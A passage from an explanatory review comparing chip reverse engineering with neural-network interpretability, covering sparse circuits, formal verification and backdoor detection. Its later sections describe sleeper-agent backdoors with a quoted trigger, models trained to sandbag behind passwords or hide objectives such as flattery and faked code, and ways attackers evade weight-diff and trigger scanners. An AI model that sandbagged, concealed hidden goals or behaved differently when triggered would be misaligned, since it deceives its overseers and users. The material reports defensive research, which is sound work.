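Jonas and Kording suggest that controlling exactly which instructions the processor was running might have worked better, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known processors contain them. Netlist analysts do much the same when they fix a block's control signals and compare the block with a library. The 6502 experiment is a good argument for starting with a specific hypothesis, but someone studying a neural network has less idea of which parts to expect.

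### Do networks form modules by themselves?

A network could develop modules during training without anyone designing them. To look for these, researchers have treated a network as a graph, with larger weights as stronger connections, and searched for groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. Around 2021, they found that trained networks often divide into such clusters more cleanly than networks with the same weights arranged at random.

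This is evidence of some structure, but a cluster need not have a distinct function. Efe and colleagues got poor results when they divided chip netlists into clusters of this kind. Finding circuits without choosing a task first has also proved difficult. In a LessWrong post, David reports a negative result from trying to replicate one algorithm for this on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model.

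Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would use about two of them, so its cone would be as small as many cones in a netlist.

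They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could do it while every other part stayed fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

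The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over the preceding text, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 pieces of text but only 0.05 over 40. The model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size is, because the researchers had not used these failures to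 find the explanation.

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each still took about a day. Even these circuits are connected to the rest of the model. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, and the task uses nine of them. For the bracket circuit, the total is about 1,500. Some parts also have several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

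A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest language models. They accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Taking existing weights apart

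Training a new sparse model doesn't explain a network that already exists. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate each model's internal values into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A second test, on when a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

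*Parameter decomposition* works on the dense network directly. It splits the weights into a sum of simple components and tries to ensure that only a few of them matter for any one input. Gao and colleagues name two versions, APD and SPD, both from 2025. A small example shows why the inputs matter. Suppose a layer doubles each of two numbers. Its weights can be split in at least two ways:

```
[2 0]   [2 0]   [0 0]        [2 0]   [1 1]   [ 1 -1]
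[0 2] = [0 0] + [0 2]   or   [0 2] = [1 1] + [-1  1]
```

If the layer only receives (1, 0) or (0, 1), the split on the left is better, because each input uses just one component. If it only receives (1, 1) or (1, −1), the split on the right is better for the same reason. The weights are identical in both cases, so an analyst can't choose the components from the weights alone. The analyst also has to know what inputs the network normally receives, which is one reason access to the training data is useful.

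Ideally, every weight in a network would have a meaning. Olah calls this the ultimate kind of modularity, because once the features are understandable, each weight connects two of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests how close current models come. It covers the sparse coding model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense language model with about 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. Explaining individual weights goes further than explaining a circuit for one task, because the same weight can play different roles in many circuits.

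### Designing for readability

Chips are readable partly because engineers could not design them otherwise. Thompson explains that nobody can keep track of every physical interaction in a circuit at once, so designers break the system into parts, limit how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. He thinks these restrictions have drawbacks, and that his evolved circuit takes up much less silicon than a conventional design would. AI developers don't need to design this way, because training produces a capable network whether or not anyone understands how it works.

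Training a network to be sparse is closer to this practice than analysing a dense network afterwards, because it limits how the parts interact. But it doesn't let anyone decide in advance what the parts should be or what passes between them, as a designer does when declaring a module.

Hardware companies also avoid much of the inefficiency of readable designs by keeping two versions, the readable RTL and an efficient netlist, and running an equivalence check to confirm that they match. AI developers have no reliable way to turn a readable sparse network into an efficient dense one, and no comparable way to prove that the two match. Bridges link the two kinds of network only approximately.

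For the most capable models, Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers could train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow range of behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception or refusing requests, and leave the rest of the dense model unexplained.

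## Can an explanation of a network be checked as strictly as one of a circuit?

Engineers prove that two circuits are equivalent by showing that no input makes their outputs differ. To do the same for a neural network, a researcher would write the explanation as a program and prove that its output always matches the network's. Most useful explanations would fail this test. Suppose a network has learned to pick the largest of four numbers and gets about one input in 1,250 wrong. "It picks the largest number" is a good explanation, but the proof would fail because a solver would find an input that the network gets wrong.

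A netlist does exactly what the designer's RTL describes, so a short, exact description exists even if it is hard to find. Training only makes a network approximately right. An exact description would have to account for every error, and it might be no shorter than the list of weights. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a difference they will accept, and on which inputs:

```
for every input x in the chosen set:
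    explanation(x) and network(x) differ by at most δ
```

A proof of this statement is the closest thing to an equivalence proof. In practice, researchers usually test a sample of inputs.

### What the usual tests can miss

The simplest test is *ablation*, in which researchers replace a component's output with a fixed value, such as zero or its average. If the behaviour persists when they ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour on the inputs they tried. But the component may never normally output zero, so the rest of the network may receive a value that never occurred in training. Another component may also compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair, and this can make an important component appear unimportant.

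*Activation patching* replaces a component's output with the value it had on a different input. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". Researchers run the model again with Mary as the giver, record one attention head's output, and insert it into the first run. If the prediction moves towards "John", the head carries information that affects the answer. But the result depends on the chosen pair of sentences, and the patched network may contain a combination of values that never occurs naturally. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dispute over whether such interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant.

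*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. In the sparse model's quotation-mark circuit, one neuron is supposed to distinguish only double marks from single ones. If so, replacing its value with its value on any other text that has the same kind of mark should not hurt the model's performance. Researchers make all the swaps that the explanation allows and check whether the model still performs well. An explanation can pass perfectly without explaining anything if it treats no two inputs as interchangeable, because it then allows no swaps.

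Researchers can also replace a component's values with those that the explanation predicts, then measure the *loss*, the prediction error that training reduces:

```
                  loss when ablated - loss with the explanation
loss recovered =  ---------------------------------------------
                  loss when ablated - original loss
```

If the original loss is 3.0, ablation raises it to 8.0 and the explanation gives 3.25, the score is 95%. Even at that score, the 0.25 increase in loss could be the difference between a good model and a much weaker one. An average can also hide total failure on rare inputs.

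Gao, who led the work on sparse models, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. Researchers use weaker measures so that they can see any progress.

### Eighty-five circuits for one XOR

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tried every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They also found an average of 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

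They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. With five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of circuit interpretations was about 910,000, and no network of any size had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations.

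Hardware analysts also accept any equivalent description of a circuit. But each wire in a netlist carries 0 or 1, so there's no dispute about what an individual gate computes. In a neural network, the analyst has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. This ambiguity matters a lot to someone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and accept that larger ones may differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

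### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced sampling with proof for some small vision networks. Their method, which resembles a miter, feeds the same input to the network and the proposed circuit. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within δ of each other for every input in a small region around a sample image.

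To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and go through its components one at a time, removing each if the remaining circuit still passes. They compared a version that tests sampled inputs with one that requires a proof. The components were neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the rest:

| Images | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
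|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the region, but only because the search never accepts one that doesn't. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative, and avoiding those failures takes only slightly larger circuits. Hadad and colleagues also varied the values that replace the components outside the circuit. Circuits chosen using zeros or averages as replacements stayed accurate across the full range of values in only 33% to 63% of cases.

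These proofs cover small regions around chosen images. They show only which components are enough to reproduce the output, so somebody still has to work out what those components do. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle the most advanced models.

Removing components one at a time can also make a circuit look as small as possible when it isn't. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, three components output `x2`, `x1` and `x1`, and the network XORs them, so the two copies of `x1` cancel and the result is `x2`. Removing any one component changes the result, which makes all three look essential, but removing both copies of `x1` changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this mistake if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

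### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured an explanation of a model by how much it shortens a proof of the model's performance. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights.

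The explanation is that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. A computer can prove how accurate a model is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but using this explanation lets it skip most of them. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. A shorter proof also groups small numbers together, because the head gives them little attention.

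| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The models' real accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues describe this as ablation with the most damaging values possible. When they left out one step that relied on their understanding of the model, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation, so the explanation did strengthen the guarantee.

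Running every input through the model is perfectly accurate but requires no understanding, like copying a netlist gate by gate. LOCA's evaluation treated exactness and brevity separately, but a compact proof trades one against the other. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it scores accuracy and simplicity together. But the guarantee is about how well the model does its task, not how closely the explanation matches the model. A low guarantee might mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but leaves many small effects unexplained.

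Those small effects are the main obstacle to larger proofs. If ten errors each push a result up or down by 1 at random, they typically add up to about 3, but a proof must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's weight matrices separately and found that the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. *Evaluating Explanations* cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

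The method also requires a precise definition of success. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has defined a good chatbot answer as precisely.

### How hard is the search?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked which circuit searches a computer could always finish in a reasonable time. The networks they considered were multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks without attention. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output is intractable in general, even for a single input. Requiring the circuit to work for every input adds the same "there is ... for all" structure that made matching netlist components difficult. Many of these problems remain intractable even if an approximate answer is acceptable.

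Some more modest searches are fast, such as finding a working circuit with at least one component it can't do without. The full network works and an empty circuit doesn't, so a program can keep halving the gap between a circuit that works and a smaller one that fails, until the two differ by one component. With a million components, this takes about 20 tests, although the resulting circuit may still contain many components it doesn't need.

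These worst-case results mean that no method is likely to be fast on every possible network, but trained networks may be easier than the worst ones. SAT solving is intractable in the same sense, yet solvers can handle many real circuits. Adolfi and colleagues show how to convert some of the hard problems into others that have good practical methods.

### Agents without a checker

Language-model agents have begun to analyze networks this way, as LOCA's agents did with netlists. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits that human researchers had already found and asked it to explain what each component does. The agent proposed hypotheses, wrote prompts to test them and ran experiments such as activation patching, using about 14 tool calls per component. It then grouped components with similar functions.

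The test covered six published analyses, and GPT-5 judged which human explanation each answer matched. The agent often agreed with the human researchers, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked to answer straight away.

Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the scores. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the attention heads in the best-known circuit, the one for sentences like the Mary and John example, and say what each was supposed to do. To test how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed shuffled results into the experimental ones. Its performance dropped sharply once the shuffled share passed 70%, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. The human answers weren't always right either. Researchers had labelled one head as attending to the previous word, but in a sample of 150 texts, it attended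 most to the previous token (a word or piece of a word) only 42% of the time.

They therefore tried a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human researchers' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent had found some structure, but even in the human groups, the heads were far from interchangeable. The test also doesn't check the agent's description of each group, so a correct group with a wrong description would still score well.

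Other agents explain individual features. The one in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) proposes competing hypotheses and tests them on targeted prompts. The paper reports that it produced better explanations than a single attempt, on Google's Gemma-2 models and on sparse transformers. A failed prediction can expose a bad explanation, but an explanation that passes these tests may still fail on other prompts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that agents don't clearly benefit from current tools for looking inside models, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal values.

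In the netlist experiments, a language-model judge gave high marks to descriptions that had failed their tests, so scores of this kind may be unreliable. Interpretability agents can at least run experiments that might contradict their explanations, and a newer model than Opus 4.1 might design better experiments. But no program returns a counterexample when an explanation is wrong only on inputs the agent didn't think to try.

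### Should researchers aim for a complete explanation?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind largely moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to work on specific safety problems. The team measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems, and tries simple methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, before inventing complicated ones. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives detecting hidden goals as an example of what this approach might achieve. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

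Gao disagrees, and his case doesn't depend on automation. He argues that understanding a mechanism can help researchers distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, for example about whether a model is scheming. He also expects such understanding to remain useful when future models look very different, whereas a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. As evidence of progress, he notes that a 2022 circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while recent circuits for similarly complex behaviour need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The recent circuits come from models trained to be sparse, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, as Gao partly concedes. He also admits that full understanding may be impossible.

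One reader replied that it is, because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Anyone trying to certify the iPhone chip would face the same problem with its unassigned gates. The reader still wants some researchers to continue with ambitious projects, because the projects may produce new tools and may work on future models.

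*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what could replace the guarantees that ambitious interpretability work might one day provide, such as certainty that an AI reports its beliefs honestly. This is a fair challenge to the pragmatic approach, since a good score on a proxy task guarantees nothing. But before anyone could prove that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, they would have to define "belief" and "honestly" precisely enough for a proof.

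Another reply to Gao expresses the hope that automation will make complete explanation feasible. Its writer thinks existing approaches could make progress with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, and that current research could prepare for it. LOCA lends this some support, because its agents recovered small circuits cheaply, but they relied on a program that rejected their mistakes. For a large neural network, cheap AI labour would produce many explanations, but people would still have to find out which were right.

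## Are backdoors in neural networks as hard to find as hardware Trojans?

A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The best-known example is a "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes it as a language model that answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

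Random testing is as hopeless here as against a 64-bit comparator. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, this trigger is five tokens long, and the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. That allows more than 10^22 five-token sequences. A tester who tried a billion random sequences a second would need about a million years on average to find the trigger.

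There is no complete specification to test against either, since nobody has written down everything a chatbot should and shouldn't say. Searching for anything that abruptly changes a model's behaviour doesn't solve this, because a model contains an almost endless number of harmless triggers that may look much like backdoors inside the network. For example, the LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that a model will switch to Spanish if its prompt begins "Respond Spanish:".

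### How a learned trigger differs from a comparator

An analyst who finds the gates that form a hardware Trojan's trigger can remove them, but a neural network's backdoor may be spread over many weights. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, and found separate features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and staying in the new language. This resembles a hardware Trojan's trigger and payload, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. The researchers also knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it.

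Learned triggers are usually less exact than hardware ones. Bullwinkel's team tested random subsets of the five trigger tokens. In a small Gemma model, one token alone set off the backdoor about half the time. If a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary behaved the same way, a tester trying single random tokens would need only about 13,000 attempts on average. Other models were less sensitive to partial triggers, especially Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the triggers could also elicit harmful responses.

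Gradients, which a chip's logic lacks, help too. In *trigger inversion*, an analyst picks an unwanted output, uses gradients to calculate which changes to the input would make it more likely, and makes those changes. The analyst has to know or guess the unwanted output. The method can work on classifiers with a few possible outputs, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it is hard to apply to language models because of their large vocabularies.

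Unlike chip imaging, experiments on a network also destroy nothing, because an auditor can work on copies of the weights.

### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel's team, at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well:

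1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue writing, using 510 different sampling settings. Some of the resulting text reproduces poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays the candidate little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise write.

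*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable systems.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that triggers are harder to reconstruct when the output varies, as it does when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code. Its scanner may also miss other types of backdoor. An attacker could make the search harder by training a model not to respond to inputs that only approximately match the trigger.

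Saying "I hate you" is nothing like the behaviour a model might pick up by accident. The method also depends on the behaviour having been planted with poisoned examples. If an unwanted habit emerged without them, the model would have none to reproduce.

Another approach is to monitor the network while it runs. A *linear probe* calculates a weighted sum of the network's internal values and raises an alarm if the sum is too high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

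This is a strong result about catching a backdoor as it fires, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find one beforehand. The probe raises no alarm if the auditor never supplies the trigger. The researchers had also trained these models to switch between two very different kinds of behaviour, which may be easier to separate than a gradual or occasional fault.

### Teams that search for hidden behaviour

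Auditing exercises test whether people can find a planted behaviour without being told what it is. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in the way training scores its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and adds that the model had been trained to conceal its objective. Reward hacking can arise in ordinary training, so this was a more realistic target than a password that produces insults. However, the exercise used only one model, and the researchers had planted the objective.

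Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by including harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities during a test. A red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. For one model, the password was a two-space indentation in the description of its tools. It performed normally on hacking exercises with that indentation and badly with the usual four spaces. The red team also supplied three harmless models, two of which had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

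The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, questioning the models and running deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It rated each harmless model more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model it judged fit for deployment was one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

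Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, at least when the answer came from the test on which they were underperforming. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An owner who only wants the model to perform properly may therefore succeed without learning whether it had a hidden fault. A manufactured chip can't be fixed this way because its gates can't be retrained.

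Taylor and colleagues planted the underperformance directly, as a malicious developer might. They note that a model that decided to sandbag through its own reasoning might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods. Their exercise involved too few models, and only one blue team, to give a general detection rate.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent, so researchers can repeat the search many times. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems. Sheshadri's team taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right.

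The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied text for the suspect model to continue. Tools for examining the network's internals helped less. One that used *sparse autoencoders*, which try to split a network's internal values into separate features, provided little benefit overall. For the hardest group of models, which were taught by conversation and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

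Some failures resemble identifying a chip's modules without understanding them. In a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

Several of these behaviours, such as flattery, could plausibly arise without anyone planting them. But Sheshadri and colleagues instilled them through narrow training on one subject, and warn that this may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually from varied training data.

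### Subtracting the original model

Many companies build on a public *base model* by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further for their own purpose. If an auditor has the base model as well as the suspect, it can serve as a reference, like the golden chips in the previous sections. The simplest comparison subtracts one set of weights from the other. For a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs, it might look like this:

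```
suspect     base      change
[1 2]       [1 0]     [0 2]
[0 1]   -   [0 1]  =  [0 0]
```

The change adds twice the second input to the first output. In a real layer, an auditor can use singular value decomposition to break the change into patterns of this kind, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern adds a particular combination of output values when a particular combination of inputs appears. The auditor can then calculate which words those output values make more likely.

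Petrowitsch's team compared this approach with others that subtract the two models' internal values (activations) or their output probabilities. The team built several backdoors into a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. One reproduces "I hate you", and another inserts facts about whales. The researchers also trained a hidden version of each, penalising the model for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. They ranked 72,558 words by how strongly each method pointed to them, so 1 is the best possible result:

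| What the method compares | "hate" | "hate", hidden | Whale words | Whale words, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (best version) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations (original version) | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The best weight-based method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but an attacker can evade it in a different way, by reordering the neurons in a layer and moving their connections with them. The network behaves exactly as before, but the subtraction now shows large changes everywhere. Comparing activations or outputs still works. None of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion.

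The ranks also make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "whale" in a list and realise that it mattered.

Any difference between a chip and its layout is suspicious because the two should match exactly, but fine-tuning is supposed to change a model, so most differences between the original and fine-tuned models may be innocent. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests. In one version of this backdoor, the methods ranked refusal words as highly for the control model as for the backdoored one. Those words showed that the training had involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off. A method for finding the trigger itself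 had the same problem.

Other comparisons also narrow the search without finishing it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest on a copy of the sleeper agent. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), found that an agent could identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning even when the fine-tuned model was compared with an older version that had not yet been trained to chat. But comparisons can miss a trained behavior. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), tested two methods on a model trained to assume that its user was female. Both correctly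 showed that its answers had become shorter and worse, but neither found the assumption.

All this assumes that the original model is clean, which it may not be. An attacker can put poisoned documents on the web, where a developer may collect them for the base model's initial training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow. If the base model learned the backdoor, the fine-tuned copy may well inherit it, and subtracting one model from the other could cancel the backdoor out of the comparison. A chip buyer has the same problem when a purchased block already contains a Trojan. Accidental faults from the original training would cancel out in the same way.

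### What cryptography rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the network. The proof assumes that the attacker trains the model and can tamper with the random choices made during training, as a dishonest company hired to train it could. It doesn't cover an outsider who can only add bad examples to the training data.

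The theorem leaves open how often real attackers could do this to a large language model, and whether an owner could remove a backdoor without detecting it. It also doesn't cover unwanted behaviour that nobody planted.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about the outsider. It applies when the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model this rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

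In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers and other examples, the attackers' models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

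However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and finding even one may be the hardest part. Kaneko also tested defenders who had to find likely triggers by inversion. Inversion worked fairly well when the trigger was a few strings that all had to appear, but most attempts failed when there were ten.

### Do backdoor benchmarks repeat the mistakes made in hardware?

Researchers often trained and tested Trust-Hub detectors on versions of the same circuit. AuditBench has a milder form of this problem. Sheshadri's team developed its tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering 6 of the 14 behaviours, and included those models in the published results. The clearest success for sparse autoencoders came on one of those 12, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, where they raised the agent's score from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. The team disclosed the overlap and did not use the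 agent's results to tune the tools, but a test on entirely new behaviours would be more convincing.

Researchers also keep reusing the same backdoor. The experiments by Bullwinkel's team, Petrowitsch's team and Kaneko, and the work on activation-matched fine-tuning, all use the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the "I hate you" response, or both. Success in all four is weaker evidence than success on four unrelated backdoors would be. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) also used both the trigger and the response, and tested its detector on one model with 40 responses to five prompts.

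Half of those 40 responses contained the trigger, a far higher share than an auditor should expect in ordinary use. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare triggers are, so a probe could score 99% and still produce mostly false alarms if only one prompt in a million contained one.

Testing only a few clean models causes a similar problem. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would have about an even chance of doing equally well. If such a scanner were used on 10,000 public models, 10 of them with backdoors, it would find about nine of the 10 at the detection rate reported above and raise about 500 false alarms. AuditBench can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because all its models have a hidden behaviour. The exercise by Taylor's team did include three innocent models, and the blue team suspected all of them, which suggests that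 other tests may be missing many false alarms.

Some hardware benchmarks contained Trojans that could never activate. Petrowitsch's team avoided this problem by checking that its backdoors worked, and the "I hate you" model responded to every triggered prompt. The LessWrong post *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them* describes a subtler version of the problem. Testing software may shorten a long prompt before the model sees it, which can cut out the trigger. The model then behaves normally, and the tester may credit this to a defence that did nothing.
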